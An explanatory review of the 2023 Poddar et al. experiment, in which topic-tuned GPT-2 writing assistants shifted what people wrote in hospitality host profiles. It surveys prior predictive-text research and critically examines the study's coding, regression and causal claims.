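# Do AI writing suggestions change what people say about themselves? The experiment of Poddar and colleagues (2023)

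## What was known before the experiment, 2017 to 2022

A writing assistant is software that suggests how to continue a text as a person types. The person can accept, replace or ignore each suggestion. In *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) asked whether these suggestions change what people say about themselves. They had 200 people introduce themselves to guests on a hospitality site, using an assistant that mostly suggested text on one topic. People tended to write more about that topic.

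The experiment drew on research into how hosts on the home-rental site Airbnb describe themselves and how much readers trust them. It also drew on a smaller body of work about how word suggestions affect a text, besides making it faster to type.

### How a writing assistant continues a text

Behind an assistant of this kind sits a language model, a statistical model that gives each possible next word a probability, based on the words already there. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, describe how this works on a phone keyboard: the system estimates how likely each word or phrase is to follow in its context, and displays the likeliest. After "The" in a restaurant review it might offer "best", "worst" or "food". To propose a whole phrase, the software repeats the step, and the probability of the phrase is the product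 of the probabilities of its words:

P(word 1, word 2, … | text so far) = P(word 1 | text so far) × P(word 2 | text so far, word 1) × …

Checking every possible phrase would take too long, so Arnold and colleagues' keyboard used beam search, which extends a limited number of promising phrases word by word and drops the rest. Their model based its predictions on at most the four preceding words. Poddar and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-2, a transformer. This type of neural network can use hundreds of preceding words, so GPT-2's suggestions can stay on a subject from one sentence to the next.

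The probabilities come from the model's training text. If that text contains more praise than complaint, the model will rank the favourable of two equally apt phrases higher because it occurs more often. Balancing the training text may not correct this. Arnold and colleagues trained their model on Yelp restaurant reviews, with equal numbers at each star rating from one to five, then compared its suggestions with what the original reviewers wrote next. At the start of sentences, crowd workers judged the suggested phrase more positive in 164 of 263 cases. Single-word suggestions showed no clear slant.

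Developers can use this dependence on training text deliberately, through fine-tuning. They take a model already trained on a large, mixed body of text and continue training it on a smaller, chosen set. At each step, the procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more probable. Afterwards the model can still produce ordinary English, but if the chosen sentences were about jobs, it will more often continue "I" with something like "work as a teacher". A tendency to suggest one topic more often than others is called a topic preference. Poddar and colleagues created topic preferences on purpose by fine-tuning three versions of GPT-2, but the Yelp result suggests that a model can acquire a slant without anyone intending it.

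### AI-mediated communication

Around 2019, researchers at Cornell and Stanford named the wider subject AI-mediated communication. The term means communication between people in which an AI system changes, extends or generates messages to achieve some communicative or relational outcome. In the talk *My AI must have been broken*, Naaman, one of the field's founders, credits the definition to Jakesch and colleagues (2019) and to Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020). Besides carrying the message, as in ordinary email, the computer helps to word it or changes how a voice sounds, as with a filter that changes a speaker's accent.

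Hancock, Naaman and Levy set out a research agenda for the field and its ethical questions. Naaman takes several design recommendations from their paper: disclosing the use of AI, defining and preventing harmful uses, ensuring equal access, and building tools that let senders signal effort. Naaman also points out that the user gains efficiency, but receivers may lose signals they relied on to judge the sender, and language and opinions may shift across a society. An evaluation that measures only how quickly the user finishes would miss these effects on receivers and society.

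Some early experiments studied readers. Jakesch and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate the trustworthiness of Airbnb hosts from their profiles. Humans had written all the profiles, but the researchers led some participants to believe that AI had generated some of them. According to Naaman, suspicion of AI was enough to lower trust. Yet readers had little basis for such suspicions. In experiments by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, first circulated in 2022, people tried to tell human profiles from ones that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had generated. For hospitality profiles, they were right 52.2% of the time, barely better than chance. Models of that generation could evidently produce passable host profiles. These studies did not address how writing a profile with such a model affects the writer.

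### Why host profiles became the test case

A host profile is an example of self-presentation, a text in which someone introduces themselves to others. It also has practical consequences, since guests use it to decide whether to stay with a stranger. Ma, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *Self-disclosure and perceived trustworthiness of Airbnb host profiles*, worked out which topics hosts write about and applied the scheme to the profiles of 1,200 hosts. There are eight categories:

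- interests and tastes
- life motto and values
- work or education
- relationships
- personality
- origin or residence
- travel
- hospitality

The scheme classifies each sentence of a profile. PyPI's *Automatic analysis of Airbnb host profiles*, the page for a software package that automates the scheme, gives two examples. The software labels "I have spent my life in the service industry" as work or education with a probability of 0.99. It labels a sentence in which the host looks forward to meeting the guest as hospitality with a probability of 1.0.

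Ma and colleagues then asked people to rate the hosts' ability, benevolence and integrity from the profile text alone. People trusted hosts with longer profiles more, and the mix of topics also made a difference. The trust score predicted which host people would choose, especially among short profiles. Morris (2017), in *Hospitable language inspires trust in Airbnb customers*, Cornell's report on the study, adds that hospitable language was the most effective, ahead of the life motto that Airbnb advised hosts to include. According to signalling theory, people give more weight to claims that are hard to fake, so facts about a host's origin, home, work or studies would be more effective than statements of interests and beliefs.

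In a follow-up, *A Computational Approach to Perceived Trustworthiness of Airbnb Host Profiles*, Ma, Neeraj and Naaman (2017) enlarged the collection to 4,180 profiles and divided them into five bands by length, so that differences in length would not obscure other differences. Within each band they compared the most trusted quarter of profiles with the least trusted quarter. Sentences about hospitality were associated with higher trust in every band from 37 words upwards. In profiles of 37 to 58 words, sentences about work or education were also associated with higher trust, while sentences about interests and tastes were associated with lower trust.

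The hospitality result is the firmest of these because it recurs across three bands and agrees with the first study. The penalty for interests is less certain. It appears in only one band, where the best prediction model sorted trusted from distrusted hosts with 51.2% accuracy on profiles the researchers had set aside, compared with 50% for guessing. The raters also agreed only moderately with one another, with an average correlation of 0.49 after an adjustment for how generous each rater was. All of these results concern perceived trustworthiness. Social language made hosts look more trustworthy, but Ma, Neeraj and Naaman cite research in which borrowers who used more of it defaulted on loans more often.

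The profile research gave people studying writing assistants a realistic task, a tested way of sorting sentences by topic, and public data for fine-tuning a model. It also suggested that the topics Poddar and colleagues chose (interests, work and hospitality) affect a reader's trust differently, so an assistant that changed the mix of topics might change how guests see a host.

### From typing speed to content

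Most research on text entry before this period could not have detected an effect on content, because participants in nearly all of the studies copied out a given text as quickly and accurately as they could. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) make this point in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* and name only a handful of exceptions, two of them their own.

In 2018, Arnold and colleagues tested whether positive or negative phrase suggestions affected the tone of restaurant reviews. They recruited 38 people, who each wrote four reviews on their own phones, 152 in all. Before starting, participants named two places where their experience had been above average and two where it had been below average, and gave each a star rating. The keyboard generated up to 400 candidate phrases at a time. It favoured phrases that resembled five-star reviews for half of the reviews and one-star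 reviews for the other half. A slanted phrase could replace a more likely one only if it was at least about 36% as probable, because people in pilot tests had ignored suggestions that seemed irrelevant. The instructions called the phrases "shortcuts" because participants might have guessed from a word like "suggestion" what the experimenters hoped to see.

Other people then scored every sentence for positive content on a scale from 0 to 2. Reviews averaged 1.22 with the positive phrases and 0.98 with the negative ones. That gap is about three quarters of the difference that one extra star in the writer's own rating would have made. Negative content did not differ significantly, but even the "negative" phrases were slightly positive on average. Participants also left more favourable comments about the positive phrases, which suggests that people may not resist a slant they find pleasant.

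Arnold and colleagues considered several explanations. A writer may accept a phrase because tapping is easier than typing. A phrase may also remind the writer of something to mention in their own words, or the phrases together may serve as examples of the tone a review should have. The experiment did not separate these possibilities. It also had no condition without suggestions, so it shows that the two sets of phrases led to different reviews, but not how much either set changed what people would otherwise have written.

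In a 2020 study, Arnold and colleagues asked 109 people to write captions for 12 photographs each, 1,308 captions in total. The keyboard always displayed three suggested words for four of the photographs, displayed none for another four, and displayed them for the remaining four only when the model's confidence passed a threshold. The main measure was predictability. A word counted as predictable if it would have been among the three suggestions before the writer entered its first letter, whether or not the keyboard was displaying suggestions at the time. This allowed the researchers to compare captions from all three conditions.

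When suggestions were always shown, captions averaged 5.6 unpredictable words, against 6.7 without suggestions, and were slightly shorter, at 13.9 words against 14.6. People wrote "man" where they might have written "hitter" or "baseball player". Arnold and colleagues conjecture that suggestions can also make a writer skip a word. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested, tap it and leave out "green". An analysis they planned only after seeing the data found fewer adjectives, including colour words, in captions written with suggestions. Saving effort cannot be the whole explanation, because captions were longest without suggestions, when people had to type every letter. The effect was small, about one word per caption, but these suggestions were single words, a weaker form of help than the phrases suggested in 2018 or the sentence completions that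 came later.

Two experiments tested whether smart replies, the suggested replies in chat programs, affect the language of conversations. Naaman describes one by Hohenstein and colleagues, first circulated in 2021 and published in 2023, in which 219 pairs of people discussed an issue. Smart replies were available to both partners, one or neither, and were positive, negative or Google's standard ones. Conversations became more positive with positive replies and more negative with negative ones. The restaurant study could not test the negative effect because its phrases were never truly negative. A smaller laboratory experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues (2021), with 35 pairs, had also found more positive language when people used Google's smart replies.

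By 2022, there was fair evidence that suggestions affect how people word things. Jakesch and colleagues were also testing whether an assistant with a fixed opinion can change its users' views, an effect they call latent persuasion. In the experiments on tone and predictability, however, the task largely determined the subject. The reviewers had already picked their restaurants, the caption writers had a photograph in front of them, and the pairs had an issue to discuss. People introducing themselves have much more freedom, because they must first choose which parts of their lives to mention. Poddar and colleagues noted that comparatively little research had examined how AI language tools might change the topics people communicate about, and none of these experiments had tested whether an assistant could influence that first choice.

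## How the 2023 experiment was built

Poddar and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of their three versions of GPT-2 and counted how many words people wrote about each topic. They hypothesised that people would write more about the topic their assistant favoured.

### Training the three models

The training sentences came from the Airbnb profiles that Ma and colleagues had collected and sorted by topic. Poddar and colleagues kept only sentences with a single topic label: 1,085 about interests, 885 about work and education, and 908 about hospitality. Ma and colleagues had labelled 5,248 sentences by hand and then trained classifiers to label an enlarged collection. Poddar and colleagues drew on both datasets and do not say how many of their sentences, if any, had machine-made labels.

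They set aside a tenth of each set for testing, so each model learned from only about 800 to 980 sentences. That can be enough because fine-tuning starts with a model that has already learned ordinary English. GPT-2 learned it from 8 million web pages, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). They fine-tuned each model for five epochs, meaning five complete passes through its training sentences. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model's internal numbers, was 0.005 after a warm-up of 100 steps. This produced the interests model, the work model and the hospitality model.

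Poddar and colleagues used GPT-2, according to their methods section, but the paper's keywords wrongly list GPT-3, a much larger successor. In the discussion, they suggest trying GPT-3 in future work. The keyword may have carried over from a companion paper at the same conference, which shares two authors and has a nearly identical keyword list. For that paper, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) used a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion, and Poddar and colleagues do not report which size they used. A literature table in *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024), a later study of co-writing, correctly lists their model as GPT-2.

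### Checking the topic preference

Poddar and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning had worked by having each model continue nine minimal prompts, including "I", "We", "My" and "As a". To label the topics of the resulting sentences, they trained three kinds of classifier on an extended version of the profile data and kept the one that performed best on test sentences, which had an F1 score of 0.86.

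F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the classifier's assignments to a topic that are correct. Recall is the share of the topic's sentences that the classifier finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1, and a low value on either measure pulls the score down. Accuracy alone can mislead when a topic is rare. Ma and colleagues' classifier for life mottos had 97% accuracy but an F1 of only 0.18. So few sentences contained a motto that a classifier could reach high accuracy by labeling almost every sentence as not containing one. Their classifiers for interests, work and hospitality scored between 0.72 and 0.79, so 0.86 looks respectable, although the tests differed.

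According to this classifier, the intended topic appeared in about 83% of sentences from the interests model, 75% from the hospitality model and 70% from the work model. Poddar and colleagues do not report what the remaining sentences were about. If most of the work model's remaining sentences were about hospitality, for example, those two assistants would have differed less than the percentages suggest. They also give no figure for GPT-2 before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the training increased each model's focus on its topic.

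A bigger problem is that participants' half-written introductions already narrowed the subject, while a minimal prompt like "My" leaves it open. OpenAI called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of the text it is continuing. If someone has typed "My spare room looks out on the", even the work model will probably go on to describe a view.

Jakesch and colleagues measured this kind of drift in the companion study, where they set up GPT-3 to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. They asked raters which opinion each suggestion expressed in a sample of those participants had seen. When the model suggested a full sentence, 86% of suggestions supported the intended view, compared with 62% when the participant had already begun the sentence. The researchers had inserted a hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence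 to keep the model arguing for the intended view. They had also tried fine-tuning, but it did not produce the intended opinion consistently.

Poddar and colleagues relied on fine-tuning alone and describe no similar check on the suggestions people saw. The topic preference in those suggestions was probably weaker than the 70% to 83% measured in the test. A weaker preference would make the three assistants more alike and any difference between the groups harder to detect, so it is unlikely to have produced a false effect. But no one can say how much exposure to a topic produced a given change in the writing.

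### The task and the participants

Poddar and colleagues recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants had to be at least 18 and proficient in English, and they received about $10 an hour. After three attention checks, they followed a link to a text editor and introduced themselves to potential guests on an online hospitality platform. The assistant made suggestions as they typed, and they submitted the text when satisfied with it.

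The software recorded how long each person took and how many suggested words they accepted. The researchers counted accepted words to separate direct influence, which works through those words, from indirect influence, where someone reads a suggestion and then writes about the topic in their own words.

The guests were imaginary, and the recruitment did not require participants to be hosts. A person whose income depends on a profile might be more careful about what an assistant adds to it. The sample was also young: 68% were between 18 and 24, 24% between 25 and 34, 5% between 35 and 44, and 3% were 45 or older. Many may have had little work experience to describe, so their writing about work could be a poor guide to how older hosts would respond.

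The researchers chose the sample size after a pilot with 30 people. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the pilot (a power of 0.80), using a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect (a significance level of 0.05). But 30 people divided among three models is only about ten per model, and an estimate from groups that small can easily be too high. If it was, the full study had less than an 80% chance of detecting the real effect.

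Poddar and colleagues rejected 12 texts of fewer than 55 words and recruited replacements. During the analysis, they removed another eight because system problems had prevented the assistant from making any suggestions. This left 192 participants.

Both exclusions came after people had started the task with their assigned assistant, which can undermine a randomised experiment. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but if researchers then remove people because of something the assistant may have affected, the remaining groups may differ in other ways. For example, if the work model's suggestions annoyed some people so much that they gave up after 40 words, the length rule would remove them from the work group only, and more patient writers would replace them. Poddar and colleagues do not say which groups the 20 excluded submissions came from. A large distortion seems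 unlikely with so few exclusions, and a system failure probably had little to do with the model's topic.

The length rule also made the introductions longer than many real ones. The three shortest of Ma and colleagues' five length bands covered profiles of up to 58 words, so a minimum of 55 words would have excluded roughly half of their collection. The experiment did not cover very short profiles, in which one accepted suggestion could make up most of the text.

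### Three assistants and no unaided group

Poddar and colleagues assigned participants to models by block randomisation, which works in small batches to keep the groups about the same size. Participants did not know which model they had. Because assignment was random, people who liked talking about their jobs were about equally likely to end up in any group. A difference in topics too large to be due to chance would therefore be evidence that the models caused it, provided the exclusions and later coding did not.

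All three groups wrote with an assistant. Unlike in ordinary writing, text kept appearing on the screen, participants stopped to read it, and accepting a phrase took less effort than typing one. The groups shared these conditions, so they cannot explain why one group wrote more about work than another. The models may still have differed in tone as well as topic. Hosts tend to write about guests in a warm, inviting tone and about their jobs more drily, and fine-tuning would pass on the tone along with the subject.

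Like the restaurant-review experiment, this one had no group writing without AI, so Poddar and colleagues can compare their assistants only with one another. Suppose people with the interests model wrote 20 more words about their hobbies than people with the work model. The interests model might have added 20 words, the work model might have displaced 20, or each might have accounted for ten. Only an unaided group could show which happened. Jakesch and colleagues had 507 of their 1,506 participants write unaided, so they could compare each assistant with ordinary writing.

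They also had no group using GPT-2 as OpenAI released it. The experiment can show whether a model deliberately tuned to strongly favour a topic affects writers, but most people will use assistants that nobody has tuned towards hobbies or jobs. How much an ordinary assistant influences its users depends on how strongly it favours certain topics, which this design did not measure.

### Sorting the words by topic

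Two researchers independently read the introductions and labelled each sentence as interests, work, hospitality or "other". If a sentence covered more than one topic, they split it into fragments or estimated how much of it belonged to each. They then added up the words for each topic.

In the invented sentence "I teach chemistry at a local school, and I will gladly cook breakfast for you every morning," the first seven words are about work and the other ten are about hospitality. Counting sentences would mean assigning this one to a single topic or crediting both equally. Counting words gives seven to work and ten to hospitality, and it also accounts for some sentences being much longer than others.

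Word counts have their own drawback, because they measure how much people write about a topic, not whether they mention it. One host can state an occupation in three words ("I'm a nurse"), while another might write 30 words about the breakfast menu. The totals also include words from accepted suggestions, so a person who accepts one long suggestion about hospitality raises the hospitality count without writing any of it.

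The coders had an interrater reliability of 87.8%, and they settled their disagreements through discussion. Poddar and colleagues do not say that they corrected this figure for chance, and it appears to be a plain percentage. Two people who labelled sentences at random would still agree some of the time. The usual correction is:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

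With four equally common labels, chance alone would produce agreement on a quarter of the sentences, and correcting for this turns 87.8% into (0.878 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.84. If one label was much more common than the others, chance agreement would be higher and the corrected figure lower. The raters in the companion study agreed 84.1% of the time, which became 0.76 after correction by Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance.

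However, correcting for chance agreement can make reliability look too low. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars, a task with known right answers. Plain agreement overstated the true reliability by 13 percentage points on average, but kappa, which corrects for chance, understated it by more than 30. The 87.8% agreement probably overstates reliability somewhat, but it gives little reason to think the coding was careless.

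The coders knew which model each participant had used, which is more worrying. An invented sentence such as "Teaching has made me a patient host" is partly about work and partly about hospitality, with no obvious place to divide it. A coder who expects users of the work model to write about work might give that topic a larger share without noticing, which would push the results towards the hypothesis. High agreement between the coders does not rule out this bias, because both had the same information and could lean the same way.

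Evidence from medicine gives a rough idea of the risk. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) reviewed 47 studies that compared trials with and without blinding, which means concealing who received which treatment. They concluded that trials probably overestimate benefits when the people assessing the outcomes know the treatment. One of the studies compared blinded and unblinded assessments of subjective outcomes within the same trials, and the treatment effect looked about 0.2 standard deviations larger in the unblinded assessments. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues describe the overall influence of blinding as modest and the evidence as mostly of low certainty. The bias may well be smaller in the 2023 experiment, because deciding whether a sentence is about a job is usually easier than judging whether a patient has improved.

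Blinded assessment is common in neighbouring fields. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, a review of 52 trials, found that all 18 trials relying on assessors' ratings reported keeping the assessors blind. Poddar and colleagues could easily have hidden the group labels from the coders. They also had a classifier, already trained to recognise the same three topics, that could have labelled the introductions without any information about the groups, but they report no comparison between its labels and the coders'.

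## What the results show and how far they go

On each of the three topics, the people who wrote most were those whose assistant favoured it. Poddar and colleagues report these average word counts for their 192 participants:

| Words written about | Interests model | Hospitality model | Work model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | 19.64 | 10.21 | 7.30 |
| Hospitality | 37.45 | 40.72 | 28.79 |
| Work | 5.58 | 6.19 | 14.26 |

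The participants wrote 21,843 words, or about 114 each. The three topics together filled only about half of a typical text, with 63 words for the interests model, 57 for the hospitality model and 50 for the work model. The coders labelled the rest "other". Judging by Ma and colleagues' scheme, it probably included where people came from and their families, personalities and travels. People wrote mostly about other things even when the assistant kept suggesting one topic.

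### The size of the gaps

People with the interests model wrote 12.3 more words about their interests than people with the work model, and 9.4 more than people with the hospitality model. Twelve words is about a tenth of an average text, or one sentence such as "I love hiking, cooking and playing the guitar with friends at weekends." But people with the work model wrote so little about their interests that the interests group wrote 2.7 times as much.

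The pattern for work is similar. People with the work model wrote only eight or nine more words about their jobs and studies than the other two groups, but their total was more than twice as high.

People with the hospitality model wrote 11.9 more words about hospitality than people with the work model, nearly the same gap as for interests. But this was an increase of only 41%, because everyone wrote a lot about hospitality. A guest might notice this gap less than the one for interests, since 29 words already cover hospitality fairly well, while seven words about hobbies can do little more than name one or two. People with the hospitality model wrote just 3.3 more words about hospitality than people with the interests model, a 9% increase.

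Some gaps would appear by chance, because people differ greatly in what they write about. Poddar and colleagues' statistical analysis gives the typical distance between a person's word count and the predicted one: 19.3 words for interests, 30.1 for hospitality and 15.6 for work. These figures allow a rough estimate of the standard error, which is how much a gap between two groups would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment with new people:

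standard error = typical distance × √(1 / size of one group + 1 / size of the other)

With about 64 people in each group, the standard error for hospitality is 5.3 words, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 10.4 words. The margins for interests and work are 6.7 and 5.4 words. The table has six comparisons between the model that favours a topic and one of the other models. The gap is larger than the margin in five of them, though only just for the 11.9-word gap in hospitality. The exception is the 3.3-word gap between the hospitality and interests models.

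This estimate assumes that the groups were equal in size and varied by similar amounts, and that the coding was unbiased. But the coders knew the assignments. If this widened each gap by 0.2 standard deviations, as in the medical comparison of blinded and unblinded assessments, only the gaps between the interests and work models would still exceed their margins.

Poddar and colleagues write that participants were "more likely" to write about the topic their assistant preferred, but they report only how much people wrote about each topic. An average of 20 words about interests could mean that everyone wrote 20 words, or that one person in five wrote 100 and the rest wrote none. The second case is probably closer to the truth. The typical distance of 19.3 words is about as large as the highest group average for interests and well above the other two. Since nobody can write fewer than zero words,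 this spread suggests that many people wrote little or nothing about their interests and a few wrote a great deal. The share of participants who mentioned each topic would have been a more direct measure of topic choice.

### The ceiling explanation

Poddar and colleagues interpreted the weaker hospitality result as a ceiling effect, in which scores are already so close to the maximum that a treatment can hardly raise them. They reasoned that participants wrote a lot about hospitality whichever model they had because they were writing for a hospitality site.

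The numbers fit this explanation poorly. Poddar and colleagues mention no maximum length in the editor, and people with the hospitality model used only 41 of their roughly 114 words on hospitality. A ceiling should also have brought all three groups close together near the top, but people with the work model wrote 12 fewer words on hospitality than people with the hospitality model. Scores near a ceiling also tend to bunch together, but word counts for hospitality varied more than those for interests or work.

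A looser version of the idea is more plausible. People may run out of things to tell a guest about breakfast and check-in, so each further suggestion adds less. This could explain why the hospitality model barely outdid the interests model. It would not explain why the work model's users wrote so much less, unless suggestions about jobs also drew them away from hospitality.

Another possibility is that interests and hospitality overlap. A suggestion about cooking or local restaurants can easily lead to an offer to cook for guests or show them around, while a suggestion about an accounting degree probably won't. The interests model could therefore have increased writing about hospitality too. But the gap may be small only by chance. With a margin of error of 10.4 words, the data are compatible with a true lead over the interests model of nearly 14 words, or with no lead.

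### What the regressions test

To check whether the differences were statistically significant, Poddar and colleagues used regression, a method that predicts one quantity from several others and estimates what each contributes. They fitted a separate regression for each topic:

words on the topic = constant  
+ a × (1 for the interests model, otherwise 0)  
+ b × (1 for the hospitality model, otherwise 0)  
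+ c × accepted words  
+ d × accepted words × (1 for the interests model, otherwise 0)  
+ e × accepted words × (1 for the hospitality model, otherwise 0)  
+ f × writing time + g × age

The work model has no term of its own because it is the baseline. The coefficients a and b show how far the other two groups differ from it:

| Words written about | Interests model (a) | Hospitality model (b) | Regression as a whole |
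|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | +9.9 (p < 0.05) | +0.2 (not significant) | significant (p < 0.01) |
| Hospitality | +9.5 (not significant) | +12.1 (p < 0.05) | not significant |
| Work | −9.9 (p < 0.01) | −5.5 (not significant) | significant (p < 0.01) |

According to these estimates, people with the interests model wrote 9.9 more words about their interests than people with the work model, and 9.9 fewer about work. Both differences are significant at the 5% level the researchers had set.

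The other results are less solid. The hospitality regression as a whole is not significant, meaning that its predictors together do not predict hospitality words reliably better than a simple average would. The coefficient of 12.1 is still some evidence, because a joint test of seven predictors can miss one that matters. The hospitality model's coefficient for work words, −5.5, is not significant either. Poddar and colleagues nevertheless describe the results for hospitality and work as similar to those for interests.

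Four of the six coefficients in the table test the hypothesis directly, because they compare a topic's own model with another. All four are in the predicted direction and three are significant, which would be hard to attribute to chance. But Poddar and colleagues do not mention correcting for the number of tests or registering their analysis in advance. Jakesch's publication list links to pre-registrations for several other experiments but not for this one. Without a registered plan, readers cannot tell whether the researchers chose this form of regression before or after seeing the data.

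The assistants also explain only a small part of why people's introductions differed. All seven predictors together account for about 10% of the variation in interest words, 6% in hospitality words and 11% in work words.

### Influence through reading alone

Poddar and colleagues report that the models changed what people wrote, and that the differences persisted when they controlled for the suggested words people accepted. They take this as a sign that the assistant also influenced people indirectly, "by merely displaying possible continuations". If they are right, ignoring an assistant's suggestions would not fully protect a writer from its influence.

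The claim rests on how the regression handles accepted words. Because the equation multiplies accepted words by the model, the gap between two groups can change with the number of words people accept. For interest words, c is −0.201 and d is 0.201, so the predicted gap between the interests and work models is:

gap = 9.9 + 0.201 × accepted words

The 9.9 is therefore the estimated gap between people who accepted nothing, not between average users. Poddar and colleagues report neither the average number of accepted words nor how many people accepted none, so we can't conclude that most of the 12.3-word difference between the plain averages came from reading the suggestions alone. If nearly everyone accepted something, the 9.9 applies to very few people in the experiment.

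They also write that people with the interests model who accepted more words wrote even more about their interests, citing the coefficient of 0.201, which was not significant. This misreads the coefficient, which only shows how the interests group differs from the work group. In the work group, each accepted word went with 0.201 fewer words about interests. In the interests group, the two coefficients cancel out:

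−0.201 + 0.201 = 0

The regression predicts the same number of interest words for someone who accepted 30 words from the interests model as for someone who accepted none, given the same age and writing time. This is strange because accepted words count towards the total. If 83% of suggested text was about interests, as in the researchers' check with minimal prompts, and people added it to what they would have written themselves, each accepted word should have raised the count by about 0.8. People may have accepted phrases in place of similar ones they would have typed. The suggestions may also have strayed from the topic, or the people who accepted most may have had the least to say about their interests. The estimates are too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

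A more basic problem is that people accept suggested words after they are assigned a model. As with the excluded texts, random assignment therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the people who accepted nothing in one group may differ from those who accepted nothing in another.

Suppose that reading a suggestion without accepting it has no effect on what people write. Half of the participants prefer to talk about their hobbies and write 20 words about them whatever the suggestions. The other half prefer to talk about their jobs and write only four words about hobbies. Both groups ignore suggestions about their favourite subject, because they already know what they want to say, and accept a few on the other subject. The people who accept nothing are then all hobby lovers with the interests model, writing 20 words about hobbies, and all job lovers with the work model, writing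 four. Comparing only people who accepted nothing would show a gap of 16 words that looks like indirect influence, although there was none.

If people instead accept suggestions that suit them, the error is in the opposite direction. Those who accepted no suggestions from the interests model would be the people who prefer to write about their jobs, so the same comparison could hide a real indirect effect.

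Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show how much this can matter. They asked people whether they would keep a state judge in office, and told some of them that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Mentioning Trump lowered support by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. When the researchers adjusted for how far people thought the judge's politics were from their own, which they had measured after mentioning Trump, the estimate shrank to 0.06 and was no longer significant. Among people who thought the judge's views were close to theirs, mentioning Trump seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. This happened because the mention made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her were more conservative in the group that had read it than in the group that hadn't.

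Montgomery and colleagues warn that such an adjusted figure is a biased estimate of the direct effect, and that the bias can be of any size and in either direction. An effect that remains after the adjustment, as in the 2023 experiment, is therefore no more reliable than one that disappears. The bias could remain even if all three groups had accepted the same number of words on average. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) explains that it depends on which people accept many or few words under each treatment, and this can differ between groups even when the overall distribution is the same. Adjusting for writing time raises the same problem, because an assistant can affect how long someone spends on a text.

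The adjustment also does not remove the direct contribution of accepted suggestions to a particular topic, because it controls for the total number of accepted words, whatever their topic. If one person accepted 12 words about hiking and another accepted 12 words about clean towels, the regression would make the same adjustment for both, although only the first person's accepted words add to the interest count.

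A better test would delete the accepted words from each text and compare what remains across the three assigned groups. This would keep everyone in the comparison and preserve the benefit of random assignment. Poddar and colleagues do not report such a comparison, though *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) later examined self-written text in data from the companion study. Even the better test would not isolate the effect of reading suggestions. If someone accepts "I love hiking" and then types "especially in the Alps", the test would count the last four words as their own, although they typed them only because of the phrase they accepted.

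It is still plausible that suggestions influence writers indirectly, by reminding them of something to mention in their own words, as Arnold and colleagues had already proposed. The regression in the 2023 paper provides little evidence for this, but the difference in total words between the groups does not depend on the regression's adjustment.

### Caveats and wider claims

Poddar and colleagues call their work an "early study" and ask for a larger replication. They tested one social setting and one language model, and they say a different model or product, such as smart replies, might give different results. They do not know whether people followed the suggestions because it was convenient or because the AI seemed to have authority, how the shift compares with other influences on what people write about, or how long it lasts. The study also had no group that wrote without AI suggestions,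 which they do not list as a limitation.

Poddar and colleagues then discuss three possible consequences that the experiment did not test. The most concrete is a change in trust. The topics in a profile affect how much readers trust its author, so an assistant that changes the topics could also change that trust. Ma and colleagues' profile research gives this some support, but only for part of the result. Its findings on work and interests came only from profiles about half the length of the average text in this experiment. The link between hospitality and trust also held in longer profiles, but hospitality is the topic on which the assistants' effect is least certain. Nobody rated the 192 introductions for trustworthiness, so the size of any effect on guests is unknown.

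The researchers also suggest that the assistant might change how people see themselves. They cite self-perception theory, the idea that people work out what they are like partly by observing their own behaviour. Someone who has just written three sentences about their job might come to think of work as a bigger part of who they are. The researchers did not test this, because they did not ask participants about themselves after the task. One paid introduction for imaginary guests also seems less likely to cause such a change than a profile that someone keeps and rereads.

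Most broadly, Poddar and colleagues suggest that if their findings extend beyond self-presentation, a language model used by millions could have an effect similar to agenda-setting, in which the media influence which subjects the public thinks about by covering some more than others. A sentence more or less hardly changes one profile, but if most people used the same assistant, its effects would all push in the same direction. The experiment provides little evidence about this, because its models had much stronger preferences than an ordinary assistant may have, and each person wrote only once.

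In the abstract, Poddar and colleagues write cautiously that AI language technologies "may change" the topics their users talk about. Naaman, one of the paper's authors, made a stronger claim in slides from around April 2023, presenting the experiment under the heading "Content shift confirmed" and adding that autocomplete suggestions "can significantly shift the content" of an online profile. The evidence supports "can", at least for differences between strongly slanted assistants, but "confirmed" is premature for a single experiment that Poddar and colleagues wanted to see repeated on a larger scale.

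## What later studies added, 2023 to 2026

After 2023, research on slanted writing assistants shifted mostly from topics to opinions. The shift began with the companion study at the same conference, which had more than seven times as many participants as the experiment of Poddar and colleagues.

### Latent persuasion

Jakesch and colleagues define latent persuasion as influence that arises because a language model makes some views easier to express than others. Unlike ordinary persuasion, it does not require anyone to compose a message or intend to convince an audience. The idea extends research on defaults, which shows that people's choices depend partly on which option is most convenient.

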